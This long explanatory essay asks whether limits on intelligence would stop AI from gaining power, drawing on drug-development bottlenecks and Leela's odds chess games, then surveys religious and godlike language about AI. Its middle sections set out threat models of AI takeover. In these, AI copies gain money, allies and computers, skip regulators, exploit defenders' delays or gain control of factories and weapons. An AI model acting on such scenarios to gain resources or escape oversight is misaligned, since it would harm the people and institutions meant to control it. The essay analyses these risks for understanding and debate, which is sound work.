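An AI that has worked out what to do still has to get it done. Suppose it designs a drug to stop a common cancer from spreading. The design depends on measurements that somebody had to take from real tumours. Chemists need ingredients, equipment and money to produce the drug. Researchers then have to test it on cells, animals and patients, and wait for the results. A regulator has to approve it, a factory has to make it in quantity, and doctors and patients have to agree to use it. A better design can shorten some of these steps and make others more likely to succeed, but it cannot replace them.

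### Marginal returns to intelligence

In economics, the marginal return to something is the extra output from one more unit of it, with everything else unchanged. For an air force that has run out of planes, the marginal return to another pilot is zero. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, applied this idea to AI by suggesting that we ask how much being smarter helps with a particular task, and over what period.

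Amodei lists five things that limit what intelligence can do. The first three are the laws of physics, the unpredictability of chaotic systems, and missing data. Particle physicists, for example, have plenty of theories but too few accelerator results to choose between them, and greater intelligence might only help them build a bigger accelerator sooner. The fourth is the speed of the outside world, since cells take time to grow and people take time to answer. Finally, laws, habits and governments slow things down, at least for an AI that respects them.

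In his essay, Amodei imagines "a country of geniuses in a datacenter", made up of millions of copies of a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He guesses it could make 50 to 100 years of progress in biology within 5 to 10 years. He thinks a few discoveries, perhaps one a year, account for more than half of all progress in biology, and that researchers could have made many of them sooner. For example, biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the immune system of bacteria, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise they could use it to edit genes.

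He is very sceptical that anyone could fit 100 years of progress into one, because some experiments have to follow others. If a project needs $n$ experiments in a row and each takes time $L$, the whole project takes at least

$$T = nL.$$

Ten six-month experiments run one after another take five years, even if the thinking between them takes no time. A more intelligent system can reduce the number of experiments, $n$, by choosing ones that reveal more. If four were enough, the project would take two years. Over a longer period, the system can also reduce the length of each experiment, $L$, for instance by finding a laboratory test that replaces a study of live animals.

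The returns to intelligence may also shrink as decisions approach the best possible ones. In a passage quoted by Asia Times, the AI researcher François Chollet compares raising intelligence to making a ball rounder, which leaves little to improve once the ball is nearly perfect. Chollet adds that machines will have advantages besides intelligence, such as speed. An AI whose decisions were no better than a good manager's could still accomplish far more by making a thousand times as many.

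### Mathematics and medicine in 2026

Intelligence goes furthest on its own in mathematics. An AI can find a proof without a laboratory, and a proof-checking program can confirm it without waiting for outside events. This helps to explain how AI systems could settle several long-standing problems, including the Unique Games Conjecture, in the autumn of 2026.

Biology has had one comparable success. In July 2021, Google DeepMind released AlphaFold's predictions of the shape of every protein in the human body. Researchers had needed about 50 years to work out half of them. Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon* (2026) explains why this problem was unusually well suited to AI. AlphaFold could learn from a huge, clean collection of known structures, and scientists already had ways to check its answers. No such collection exists for cancer, which is more than 200 diseases. Much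 of the necessary data doesn't exist yet, and some of it is hard to collect. For example, measuring a tumour cell's contents kills the cell, so nobody can then watch it evolve.

Robots cannot yet do most of this work. Jacob Kimmel, who runs the biotechnology company NewLimit, told Transformer that nobody can build anything like the human hand. Laboratory work also involves many small decisions based on faint signals, such as the resistance of a badly placed electrode.

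Transformer also points out that no drug labelled as AI-discovered has reached the market. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because drugs usually take 12 to 15 years to go from research to approval, according to OpenAI. A drug that researchers began developing from AlphaFold's 2021 predictions would therefore normally arrive in 2033 or later.

Better drugs would not automatically make trials faster. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* separates a trial's chance of success from its speed. According to OpenAI's figures, only 7.9% of drugs that enter human trials win approval. If AI raised that to 50%, companies would get about six times as many approved drugs from the same number of trials, but each drug could still take years to test. Clinical development takes a median of 8.3 years. The FDA's review takes only 9.9 months, so abolishing it would save less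 than a year.

Amodei argues that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, and the arithmetic supports him up to a point. Suppose that a trial divides patients into two equal groups and that the drug multiplies the death rate by $h$. To have an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual level of significance, researchers have to wait until the number of deaths reaches about

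$$\frac{31.4}{(\ln h)^2}.$$

A trial needs about 630 deaths to detect the effect of a drug that cuts the death rate by a fifth ($h = 0.8$), and about 65 for one that halves it. A trial of a much better drug can therefore give a clear result sooner, or with far fewer patients.

This doesn't help when a result takes a fixed time to appear. The drug-development writer Ruxandra Teslo, whom Transformer also cites, notes that finding out whether patients stay in remission for five years takes five years. Researchers could look for an earlier sign, such as a substance in the blood that predicts survival, but they would first need data from ordinary trials to show that it works. Asimov Press' *Levers for Biological Progress* discusses Amodei's forecast and concludes that biologists would have to get much better at running experiments quickly and collecting good data. Amodei agrees that these are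 the main constraints, so the dispute is about how quickly AI could ease them.

### Capability without power

In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue more broadly that the word "superintelligence" confuses capability with the power to change the world. They expect AI to become far more advanced, but they say that separating the two rebuts the idea that superintelligent AI would make human labour superfluous (quoted in Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). They expect people and organisations to keep most control, and more and more human work to consist of directing and checking AI.

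People can limit an AI's power without making it less capable. Velikov's summary of *AI as Normal Technology* lists several of the essay's methods, including monitoring, automatic cut-offs and "least privilege", which means giving a program only the access it needs for its task. For example, an accounting system may need to read invoices but not send payments.

Narayanan and Kapoor later clarified in a guide on their website, AI as Normal Technology, that "normal" was not meant to trivialise the work of adapting to AI, and that "AI as Technology" would have been a better title in an ideal world. In February 2026 they published work with Stephan Rabanser on the gap between what AI can do and what it does reliably. Kapoor told the Carnegie Endowment that even capable systems need human and institutional choices before they have real-world power.

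People may well make those choices, however. Suppose a shop lets an AI agent order stock because waiting for a manager loses sales. Its competitors do the same, and later they let their agents negotiate prices and hire delivery firms. People choose every step, yet they may end up with little control over the result. "Control Inversion", a paper by Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, similarly argues that AI will increasingly absorb power as it becomes more autonomous, rather than giving power to its user as a tool does (summarised by Clark, 2025, in *Import AI 435*). Narayanan and Kapoor are right that capability and power are different, but that distinction alone isn't enough to predict whether people will keep the power, because that depends on how people behave.

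Amodei expects the returns to intelligence to be especially large in conflicts. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), he writes of "enormous returns to intelligence in terms of power in the world" and suggests that a nation with powerful AI could have the kind of advantage over a nation three years behind that Second World War marines would have over medieval swordsmen. This is consistent with his caution about medicine, because a disease is equally hard to cure whoever is trying, while each side in a conflict only has to be better than the other.

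### Chess with missing pieces

In chess, we can measure how far skill makes up for fewer resources by having the stronger player start without some of its pieces. Leela Chess Zero is a program that plays far better than any person, and its developers have trained versions of it for these "odds" games. The results below come from the project's *Fine tuning lc0 network for odds games* (2024), *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) and *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026), and from *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (2025), a forum post by the grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs the bots.

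| Leela starts without | Opponent | Time for each opponent | Result for Leela | Leela's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A knight | Aleksandr Lenderman | 15 minutes, plus 10 seconds a move | 14 wins, 2 draws, 2 losses | 83% |
| A knight | Hikaru Nakamura | Blitz (a few minutes) | 14 points to 2 | 88% |
| A rook | Hikaru Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 7 wins, 5 draws, 2 losses | 68% |
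| A rook | Grandmasters in the world top 50, average rating 2714 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses | 75% |
| A rook | 17 players in Jerusalem, average rating 2166 | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses | 71% |
| Its queen, while the opponent lacks a knight | Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | 14 points to 20 | 41% |
| Its queen | Hikaru Nakamura | Bullet (usually about a minute) | Match drawn | 50% |

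Lenderman, Nakamura and Xiong are all grandmasters, and Xiong's blitz rating is over 2700. He was the only player to come out ahead in the queen-for-knight challenge, although several other grandmasters tried. Players needed more than 70 moves on average to beat Leela in that challenge, despite starting with a huge advantage.

Leela wins these games by making it hard for people to avoid mistakes. *Why Leela Plays Bad Moves (That Work)* explains the idea with rock, paper, scissors. Against someone who plays rock half the time, always choosing paper wins more often than choosing at random. The odds versions of Leela similarly learn from models of human play and choose moves that people tend to answer badly. They also avoid even exchanges of pieces because, as Kaufman points out, being behind by nine to eight is better than being behind by five to four.

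General chess strength matters less than this special training. Komodo Dragon, another program far stronger than any person, won 3 games, drew 8 and lost 10 in three knight-odds matches against grandmasters, at the same time limit as Lenderman's match. It scored 33%, compared with Leela's 83% against Lenderman. The gap is large, though the opponents were different and Lenderman's match was unofficial.

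Extra thinking time helps people a great deal. Starting without a rook, Leela performed like a player rated 2909 against top grandmasters in blitz, but only like one rated 2321 in the slow games in Jerusalem. It moved at blitz speed in both, so only its opponents had more time in the slow games. The comparison is rough, since many of the Jerusalem players were young and probably better than their ratings.

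Kaufman estimates that in slow games Leela would be evenly matched with an international master (rated about 2400) at rook odds and a strong grandmaster (about 2600) at knight odds. Players above those ratings should win more than they lose. The knight-odds estimate is less certain because Leela played only two such games in Jerusalem. When Leela plays without its queen, lower-rated players can win even in blitz. *I toast to LeelaqueenOdds and its creators* (Kaufman, 2025) describes a survey of games from spring 2025 that put the break-even point at a rating of 2767 on the chess site Lichess, where Xiong is rated over 2850.

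Skill eventually stops compensating for missing pieces because the side with less material has too few options. In the comments on *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, someone who had played perhaps 15 ordinary games of chess describes beating Leela on the ninth attempt when it started without its knights and bishops. The player traded pieces until Leela had few moves left, then checked that each was harmless. The humans who won in Jerusalem also simplified their games, though at rook odds this took great care, and none won with an accuracy score below 97%. A player who made no mistakes would presumably beat Leela every time.

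### How far chess can stand for the world

In some ways chess exaggerates what intelligence can do. Nothing on the board is hidden, the rules never change, and neither side has to run an experiment. Leela's odds bots have played over a million games, and losing one has no consequences. An AI that tried to overthrow a government would have no comparable practice and might not get a second chance.

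In other ways, chess understates how much power intelligence can bring. The chess engine Leela cannot buy a replacement rook or recruit its opponent's pieces. Outside chess, a clever agent can use an early success to gain money, allies and more computers, so it may not stay at a disadvantage for long.

Defenders in a real conflict could also get help, including from their own AI. The Jerusalem organisers had to make sure that no player secretly used a chess program, because someone with an extra rook and an ordinary program would almost certainly have won.

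The results therefore disprove the claim that a large advantage in resources always beats an advantage in skill. They also show that the outcome depends on how large each advantage is, how much time the defender has and how much room there is for mistakes. They do not estimate how much an advantage in intelligence would help in a war or a struggle for political control.

### The argument from sufficient advantage

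An AI would not need unlimited ability to cause a catastrophe, meaning an event that kills much of humanity or permanently takes control of the future away from people. A sufficient advantage in the relevant abilities could be enough. The argument runs:

1. Power over people depends partly on abilities in which people are well below the best possible performance, such as finding flaws in software, developing weapons, planning and persuading.
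2. AI systems could gain a large advantage in these abilities, either because each system is better than the best people or because great numbers of them work together quickly.
3. Some of these systems will have, or will be able to get, enough access and resources to use their advantage.
4. Some of them will use it in a catastrophic way, because their goals conflict with human interests or because someone directs them to.
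5. People and other AI systems will not stop them in time.
6. Therefore, AI will cause a catastrophe.

If $a$ is the size of the AI's advantage and $d$ is the disadvantage it has to overcome, including the defenders' resources, time and allies, it succeeds when

$$a > d.$$

These quantities have no agreed units, but the inequality shows that a limit on intelligence prevents catastrophe only if it keeps $a$ below $d$. Leela, a chess program, is finite, but its advantage over most people still outweighs the loss of a rook.

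The conclusion can be no more probable than the least probable premise, so someone can accept that AI will greatly exceed people and still consider a catastrophe unlikely. The limits set by logic, physics and chaos mostly affect the size of the advantage in premise 2. They are much less relevant to the later premises, where the disputes are about access, goals and defences.

Amodei's worry does not depend on AI having unlimited ability. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), he says the level of AI that raises concerns for civilisation is the one he described in 2024, which is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields.

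### The comparison with chimpanzees

Yudkowsky and Soares support the argument by comparing people with chimpanzees. They point out on the website of If Anyone Builds It that human intelligence has many limitations but was still enough to put people on the moon. People are not all-knowing, and they are weaker than chimpanzees of the same size, yet whether wild chimpanzees survive now depends largely on what people do with their forests.

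A common objection is that people gained their power through culture and numbers. A person alone in a forest without tools has little power over a group of chimpanzees. People with brains much like today's have existed for perhaps 300,000 years, but for most of that time they were few and could not build anything like a factory or an aircraft. Their power grew as each generation added to what earlier ones had learned. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly attribute human power to tools.

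This is a good objection to the idea that one very intelligent individual would automatically be powerful, but it is less effective against the sufficient-advantage argument, because AI can have culture and numbers too. Language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing, so they start with much of what people took thousands of years to discover. Developers can also run as many copies of a model as their computers allow. Chimpanzees had just as long as humans to build a culture but accumulated far less, which suggests that intelligence was necessary, even if not sufficient.

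The comparison with chimpanzees is also weak because people design AI systems, test them, decide which ones to release and control the electricity they run on. This gives people chances to prevent a catastrophe that chimpanzees never had, though only if people notice the danger and act.

### Many human-level systems

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argued in a 2022 essay, "AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined", that AI might not need to be smarter than people to defeat them. Training an AI takes far more computing power than running it, so Karnofsky estimated that whoever trained the first human-level AI could use the same computers to run several hundred million copies for about a year. If those copies shared a goal hostile to people, they could earn money, recruit human allies and establish themselves somewhere people could not easily reach.

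The number of copies depends on how expensive the AI is to train and run. Amodei wrote of millions of copies in 2024, then of 50 million in *The adolescence of technology* and 100 million in his policy essay. These figures are better read as illustrations than forecasts. Genewein and colleagues estimate that better chips, more spending and more efficient programs together increase the effective supply of computing power about tenfold a year. If that continued for ten years, developers could run ten billion copies of an AI for every one they can run today, though they might instead use much of the extra computing power for larger models.

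A large population of copies would have weaknesses that a human population of the same size lacks. Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, so 100 million of them would not have 100 million independent ideas. The copies would also all depend on data centres, which are large, easy to find and need a constant supply of electricity. But they may also be more likely than people to share a goal, which would help them cooperate. Karnofsky's case therefore does not need superhuman intelligence, but it relies heavily on premises 3 and 4, that the copies could get what they need and would use it against people.

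### Defenders and delays

Defenders would have AI too, and they may outnumber attackers. This could help greatly in computer security, because the same AI that finds a flaw can draft the repair, as OpenAI's models did for the Linux kernel. A company that installs the repair before attackers exploit the flaw is safe from it, so the benefit depends largely on how quickly system owners install repairs.

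Amodei notes in his policy essay that severe biological risks may be harder to manage than attacks on computers, because attackers have a strong advantage over defenders and the damage could be much greater. Regulators approved the mRNA vaccines for COVID within nine months, far faster than usual, but a new disease can spread around the world in weeks. Vaccine makers also have to run safety trials, a delay that attackers would not face.

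Defenders' own AI helps them only if it is nearly as capable as the attackers' AI and works for them. If the danger came from the most capable model available, defenders might have only weaker models or other copies of the same one. Defenders could still outnumber it or have far more computing power, much as opponents of the chess engine Leela start with more pieces in odds games.

Bottlenecks may also give people time to respond. An AI that needed new factories, laboratories or armies would take months or years to build them, and people might notice. The Jerusalem results suggest that such time can be very valuable. This delay is a strong objection to scenarios in which a single AI suddenly overwhelms a prepared world.

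Some bottlenecks slow down only those who obey the rules. Amodei's list of limits includes the law and the need to avoid harming people, which he notes apply to an AI that respects them. An AI or a person willing to steal money, skip safety tests or ignore a regulator would avoid some of the delays that hold back cures, though not the physical ones. An AI might also behave well while companies removed the bottlenecks for it by building factories and giving it control of them. In that case, delay would help people only if they used the time to find out what the AI was likely to do.

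### Which scenarios depend on unlimited ability

Some catastrophe scenarios become much less plausible without unlimited ability, while others never depended on it.

| Scenario | What it requires | Effect of dropping unlimited ability |
|---|---|---|
| An AI confined to one computer takes over the world within days | Almost no delay in getting access, equipment and allies | Much weaker |
| An AI invents a completely new weapon by thought alone, and it works the first time | Enough data without further experiments | Much weaker |
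| An AI carries out a detailed plan over many years without observing or correcting anything | Very accurate long-range prediction | Much weaker |
| An AI can talk any person into anything | Unlimited persuasion | Weaker, but persuading some people may be enough |
| A group uses AI to make a biological weapon | Expert knowledge, materials and some laboratory work | Unchanged |
| A government or company uses AI to seize power | Many competent systems and control of weapons or institutions | Unchanged |
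| People gradually hand over control to AI | Competent systems and strong incentives to use them | Unchanged |

If AI has limits, the claim that people would certainly lose a conflict with a superintelligence is also weaker. Defenders could try to exploit those limits, for example by restricting the AI's access or acting before it has built what it needs. Their chance of success would depend on the scenario.

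Seizing power with AI does not require anything close to omnipotence. Amodei's example is a fully automated army of drones, which could carry out illegal orders that human soldiers might refuse. The drones would have to be good enough to replace the soldiers, and someone would have to build them and keep control of them.

A sudden takeover is more plausible if the AI already has much of what it needs. A system confined to one computer would have to get money, equipment and help before it could do much. One that already ran factories, managed power grids and wrote most of the world's software would have fewer steps left, even if it were no more intelligent.

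## Where godlike descriptions of AI come from and who uses them

Some godlike descriptions of AI borrow an attribute from religion, such as knowing everything. Others borrow a story about what will happen because of AI, such as the world being saved or ending. Speakers often combine the two, but only the attributes imply unlimited capability, since a limited AI could still save or end the world.

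### Borrowed attributes

Theologians have traditionally described God as all-powerful, all-knowing, present everywhere and beyond human understanding. People have used versions of all four for AI.

"It really is godlike," Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks and now warns about the dangers of AI, told the Associated Press in 2025. *AI apocalypse?* (Fauria, 2025) quotes the remark without explaining which godlike attribute he meant. Ray Kurzweil is more specific in the same report. He predicts that by 2045 people who have merged with AI will have expertise in every field and be "a million times more powerful", which would be an enormous but finite gain.

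Avi Schiffmann's company makes an AI companion that people wear as a pendant. In a clip used in the Center for Humane Technology's *Greg Epstein on the "Tech-God Complex"*, he compares talking to such an AI with talking to God, because it is "an omnipresent entity that you talk to with no judgment". "Omnipresent" here means in practice that the user carries the AI around all day.

The idea that AI is beyond understanding has some basis in fact, because developers often cannot explain why a neural network gave a particular answer. In 2020 the researchers Alexander Campolo and Kate Crawford coined the term "enchanted determinism" for the habit of treating such systems as both magical and certain. When a program makes correct predictions that nobody can explain, it starts to look like an oracle. But researchers' failure to understand a system so far is not evidence that nobody could understand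 it.

### Borrowed stories

Five religious story patterns turn up regularly in talk about AI.

| Pattern | Traditional version | Version about AI |
|---|---|---|
| Creation | God makes people | People are the gods of Tesla's Optimus robots (Elon Musk, 2026) |
| Prophecy | A chosen messenger announces what is coming | The heads of the four big American AI companies are "modern-day prophets" (Max Tegmark, 2025) |
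| Salvation | The faithful rise in new bodies and never die | People merge with AI and leave their biological limits behind (Ray Kurzweil, since the 1990s) |
| Judgement | God punishes those who refused to serve | A future AI punishes people who knew it might exist and did not help to build it ("Roko's basilisk", 2010) |
| Apocalypse | The Antichrist appears before the end of the world | AI could help to bring about the Antichrist (Peter Thiel, 2025) |

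Musk's remark comes from a podcast preview that IBTimes UK's *'To Optimus, We Are the Gods'* (2026) reported on 1 December. Fauria reports the statements by Tegmark, Kurzweil and Thiel. Roko's basilisk began as a post by a user named Roko on LessWrong, an online forum about rationality and AI.

Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, was criticising the AI companies. He said each of their leaders claims that AI is so dangerous that he must build it and nobody else may. Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, was speaking as a Christian. In his 2025 lectures, he described an Antichrist who wins power by promising to protect people from disasters such as runaway AI, so in his account the danger comes partly from those who want to stop the technology.

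The podcaster Joe Rogan has suggested that the Second Coming could be Jesus returning as AI. The Irish Times' *You don't think Jesus Christ could return as AI?* (2025) quotes his reasoning: Jesus had a virgin mother, "and what is more virgin than a computer?"

### How scholars explain the language

Religion entered the discussion at the start of AI research. In his 1950 paper "Computing Machinery and Intelligence", Alan Turing considered the objection that thinking requires an immortal soul, which God gives only to people. He replied that building a thinking machine would no more usurp God's power to create souls than having children does. Science fiction writers soon imagined a machine that was a god. In Fredric Brown's short story "Answer" (1954), engineers connect all the computers in the universe and ask whether there is a God, and the machine replies that there is now.

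In *The Religion of Technology* (1997), the historian David Noble traced the connection between religion and technology back to the ninth-century philosopher John Scotus Eriugena, who thought the practical arts could help people recover the perfection Adam had lost. Noble followed this hope through monks and early modern scientists to the engineers behind spaceflight, genetic engineering and AI. He concluded that technology and Christianity had developed together in the West, although people now usually think of them as opposites.

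In the SSRC's *Digital intervention*, J. Barton Scott and Pamela Klassen, who study religion at the University of Toronto, treat AI as the latest chapter of the history Noble describes. They also point to a more local origin, the California counterculture that surrounded Silicon Valley as it grew. That counterculture included the *Whole Earth Catalog*, a guide to tools and ideas for people who wanted to live differently, and the Esalen Institute, a spiritual retreat. Many of the people involved were both engineers and spiritual seekers.

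Robert Geraci, a scholar of religion and technology, first noticed apocalyptic language about AI in the early 2000s. In *Apocalyptic AI* (2010), he compared popular books by Kurzweil and the roboticist Hans Moravec with ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses. In the ancient texts, believers feel out of place in a corrupt world and expect God to replace it with a perfect one, where they will live in new and glorious bodies. Moravec and Kurzweil similarly regard the human body as a limitation. They expect machine intelligence to transform the world and hope that people will live on in computers. Geraci told Fauria that such writers "slide out God" and put supposed laws of science in God's place.

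This comparison depends on an older meaning of "apocalypse". The Greek word means "revelation", and Domenico Agostini, who studies ancient apocalyptic literature, points out that it was not a negative term. Apocalypses encouraged people during persecution by promising that something better was coming. Kurzweil's optimistic forecasts are apocalyptic in this sense.

Geraci thinks the language has changed little since he began studying it but has become far more common. He gives two reasons. First, Altman now has a financial incentive to announce that human-level AI is close, while twenty years ago promoting the same fantasy earned almost nothing. Second, people are naturally religious, so AI may appeal most to those who have given up ordinary religion. The second reason is harder to test because it would explain religious language among both believers and atheists.

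Similar stories can also have separate origins. Anyone who hopes to escape death will probably imagine doing without a body that wears out, whether or not they have read the Book of Revelation. Many transhumanists, who want to use technology to overcome human biological limits, are firm atheists. The writer Meghan O'Gieblyn discussed this in The Nation's *The Religious Foundations of Transhumanism* (2024), but still finds close parallels between their hopes and Christian ideas of resurrection. Noble's history shows that many inventors had religious aims, but it cannot show that a particular engineer today got an idea from Christianity.

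Beth Singler, an anthropologist at the University of Zurich, has studied how people use these ideas. In a 2019 article she compared a transhumanist conference in Britain, where speakers looked forward to an end to suffering and death, with the despair that Roko's basilisk caused some LessWrong users. Both groups expected AI to transform everything but disagreed about whether this would be good. She has also studied images that put a robot in Michelangelo's *The Creation of Adam*, and social media posts by people who feel "blessed by the algorithm" when a website happens to favour them.

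More recently, some users have come to believe that a chatbot has put them in touch with a new god. In Brickell's interview *Why AI Can't Escape Religion*, Singler says these gods fit existing types even when their followers claim a new revelation. Chatbots recombine the texts they were trained on, so an old religious idea can seem original to someone who hasn't seen it before. She also warns against treating religions as uniform, since members of the same faith often disagree about AI.

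### Description or accusation

Scholars disagree about whether calling AI a religion describes it or criticises it, and the same comparison can do both. In the early nineteenth century, western New York had so many religious revivals that it became known as the "burned-over district". Scott and Klassen compare that period with today's excitement about AI, which they argue scholars of religion could help explain. In the Washington Post article *Silicon Valley has embraced a strange new faith*, Shullenberger (2026) made the same comparison as part of an attack on the AI companies, whose rivalry reminded him of feuding sects. His evidence includes an essay in which the teenage Yudkowsky called the pursuit of superintelligence "the Interim Meaning of Life".

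Scott and Klassen are not neutral either. They think talk of a coming robot god distracts people from the growing power of a few companies. In The Christian Century, Greg Epstein, a humanist chaplain and the author of *Tech Agnostic*, argues that technology has become an object of worship in Silicon Valley. Others use "religion" as an insult. Dylan Baker, a former Google engineer, told Fauria that AI leaders resemble people who join cults when the future frightens them, except that the leaders have billions of dollars.

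Singler objects to this use of the word. She told Brickell that religion "should not be a dirty word". She thinks people who use it only as an insult miss the chance to examine their own habits and to learn from religious thinkers, who have worked on similar questions for thousands of years.

Part of the disagreement is about definitions. If a religion is whatever gives someone's life an ultimate purpose, AI can be one. When Fauria asked Kurzweil whether AI was his religion, he eventually said yes. But by that definition, a political party or a football club can be a religion too, so we learn little about AI by calling it one. If a religion requires worshipping a god, very few people in the AI industry belong to one that involves AI.

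Story patterns are also easy to find if a reader looks for them. Fauria lists Amodei's hope that AI will defeat most diseases as an example of increasingly religious language. The passage contains no religious words, and doctors hoped to defeat diseases long before computers existed. Fauria also lists Altman's remark that people are ceasing to be the smartest thing on Earth, but this is an ordinary comparison that could turn out to be true or false.

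### People who build or fund AI

The clearest case of AI worship is Way of the Future, a church founded in the 2010s by Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on self-driving cars at Google and Uber. Mind Matters (2024) quotes its application for tax exemption, which gives its purpose as the "worship of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence". In 2017 Levandowski told Wired that this god would not make lightning or hurricanes, but asked what else anyone would call something a billion times smarter than the smartest person. Even he did not claim that the machine would be all-powerful, only that it would greatly exceed people.

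Levandowski closed the church a few years later and said in 2023 that he was reviving it. Epstein tried repeatedly to reach him between 2018 and 2021 but got no reply, according to The MIT Press Reader's *Silicon Valley's Obsession With AI Looks a Lot Like Religion*. Levandowski has since returned to mainstream technology conferences.

Altman originally used the phrase "magic intelligence in the sky" to describe a product. He told the Financial Times in November 2023 that OpenAI really sold one thing, intelligence, and that ChatGPT and its other services were only channels into it. "The sky" presumably referred to cloud computing.

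In April 2023 the same newspaper had published an essay by Ian Hogarth, an investor in more than 50 AI start-ups, who called for a slower race towards "God-like AI". He thought the abbreviation AGI didn't convey how much was at stake. He defined God-like AI as a superintelligent computer that learns and develops by itself, understands its surroundings without supervision and can transform the world. This definition is frightening, but it includes neither omniscience nor omnipotence. Two months later the British government chose Hogarth to lead its new AI taskforce.

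Musk has used religious images for more than a decade. In 2014 he said, "With artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon," a line that Afifi-Sabet (2026) revisited in TechRadar. He was thinking of stories in which a man with a pentagram and holy water is sure he can control the demon. In the December 2026 podcast, he called the worship of AI inevitable because "people worship just about anything" (Radar Digital, *Elon Musk predicts humans will worship AI as a god*, 2026). He also told a version of Brown's story as an old joke among AI researchers.

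In the same interview, Musk predicted that digital intelligence would exceed that of all humanity by several orders of magnitude, even if there were trillions of people. But he also wanted to preserve humanity as a safeguard because superintelligent systems might have vulnerabilities of their own, which implies that their abilities would have limits.

Some people inside the industry dislike this way of talking. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay on the benefits of AI, Amodei wrote that it was dangerous to see practical technological goals "in essentially religious terms". He was put off by AI leaders who talked as if they were prophets leading their people to salvation. In January 2026 he wrote that some of the loudest warnings about AI had also been quasi-religious. He prefers the term "powerful AI", and his "country of geniuses in a datacenter" is a deliberately worldly image.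 The title of the 2024 essay is less worldly, as it comes from a 1967 poem by Richard Brautigan in which machines watch over people and animals.

While promoting his company's AI, Meta chief executive Mark Zuckerberg mocked rivals who talk about "one true AI" as if they thought they were "creating God or something". Tegmark wants AI to remain a tool, and calls the race to superintelligence a "pseudoreligious pursuit" of an alternative God. Both men reject the idea of building a god, but they also spread the comparison by repeating it.

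### Churches and clergy

*Antiqua et nova*, a note that two Vatican departments issued in January 2025 with Pope Francis's approval, sets out the Catholic Church's view. It says that some people now turn to AI for meaning, and that putting something people have made in God's place is idolatry. It adds that AI might prove more seductive than older idols because it can speak, or at least appears to, whereas the idols mocked in a psalm have mouths but cannot speak.

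The note also rejects the idea that AI has godlike attributes. It describes AI as fallible and as "a pale reflection of humanity", because people design it, produce the material it learns from and keep it running. Anyone who worshipped it would really be worshipping humanity. The departments, like Scott and Klassen, also object to the phrase "the cloud" because it makes data seem independent of the machines, cables and energy it relies on.

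The Vatican's note denies that AI is a god, but it also states that AI's possible threat to humanity's survival "demands serious attention". It treats deliberate misuse by people as more pressing.

Pope Leo XIV, who succeeded Francis in 2025, has called AI the biggest challenge facing humanity. He made it the subject of his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, a papal letter with much more authority than a note from a Vatican department. PBS's *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto* reported that the encyclical, released in May 2026, condemned the "culture of power" behind the AI race and urged developers to put the common good before profit. Christopher Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at the launch. Church leaders and technology executives had already been meeting for nearly a decade in a series called the Minerva Dialogues, according to USCCB's *In first encyclical,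 Pope Leo urges world to 'disarm' AI* (2026).

Other Christian writers share the worry about idolatry. The scholar who blogs as religionprof wrote in *Religion And Rogue AI* (2026) that he was less afraid of a machine rebellion than of people treating "the work of their hands as divine". McFarland's *Is AI humanity's path to Godhood?*, a reply to Musk, accepts that AI may bring near-miraculous benefits but denies that technology can make anyone omnipotent or save a soul. *Machine Intelligence, Artificial General Intelligence, Super-Intelligence, and Human Dignity* (2025), by the theologian Ted Peters, cites Noreen Herzfeld, a computer scientist and theologian. Herzfeld considers it a category error to treat AI as a person, since a computer has no consciousness, emotions or will.

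Some preachers give AI a much larger role. In October 2026 the Wall Street Journal described a sermon at Gospel Light Baptist Church in Orangeburg, South Carolina, which has a congregation of about 150. Pastor Joseph Hutchinson started from the Book of Revelation and told them, "AI wants to be God." On Herzfeld's view this is a mistake, because wanting something requires a will. *AI Has a God Problem* (Higgins, 2026) reports that Hutchinson chose the subject because church members kept asking about it. In roughly 50 years of preaching, he had not heard as much anxiety about anything else, including wars and the economy. He also thought that gloomy predictions from outside the church were leading people to conclude that "the preacher must have been right".

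## What godlike descriptions do to people's expectations

Critics of godlike language about AI mostly assume that it changes what listeners expect. The suspected mechanism has three steps, and researchers could test each of them:

1. A word such as "godlike" brings to mind a bundle of attributes that people associate with gods.
2. Listeners apply attributes that the speaker never mentioned, such as that the AI is never wrong, sees everything or is impossible to resist.
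3. These beliefs lead to trust, fear or resignation.

Suppose a company calls its system "godlike" because it finds software flaws faster than any person. One customer may stop checking the system's work, and another may decide that nobody could ever control it, but its speed at finding flaws justifies neither response.

The relevant studies measure three things: how thinking about God affects people, whether people already see AI as godlike, and how people react to a text about AI. Testing the effect of the description itself would require an experiment in which some people read a text that calls AI godlike and others read the same text without that word. No published experiment appears to have done this, so the evidence that godlike descriptions change people's expectations is indirect, and some of it is poor.

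### Whether AI reminds people of gods

In *God-like robots*, Spatola and Urbanska (2020) asked 76 psychology students at a French university about their attitudes to gods, AI, robots, humans and animals. Six questions were about positive attitudes, such as whether the student could trust the entity to protect them, and four were about anger and disappointment. A statistical method that groups similar ratings put AI and robots in one group with gods, and humans in another with animals.

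But similar ratings can have different causes. A student might expect no protection from a god because she doesn't believe in any, and none from a robot because the only robots she knows are floor cleaners. The students also said they knew little about AI, and they answered before ChatGPT existed.

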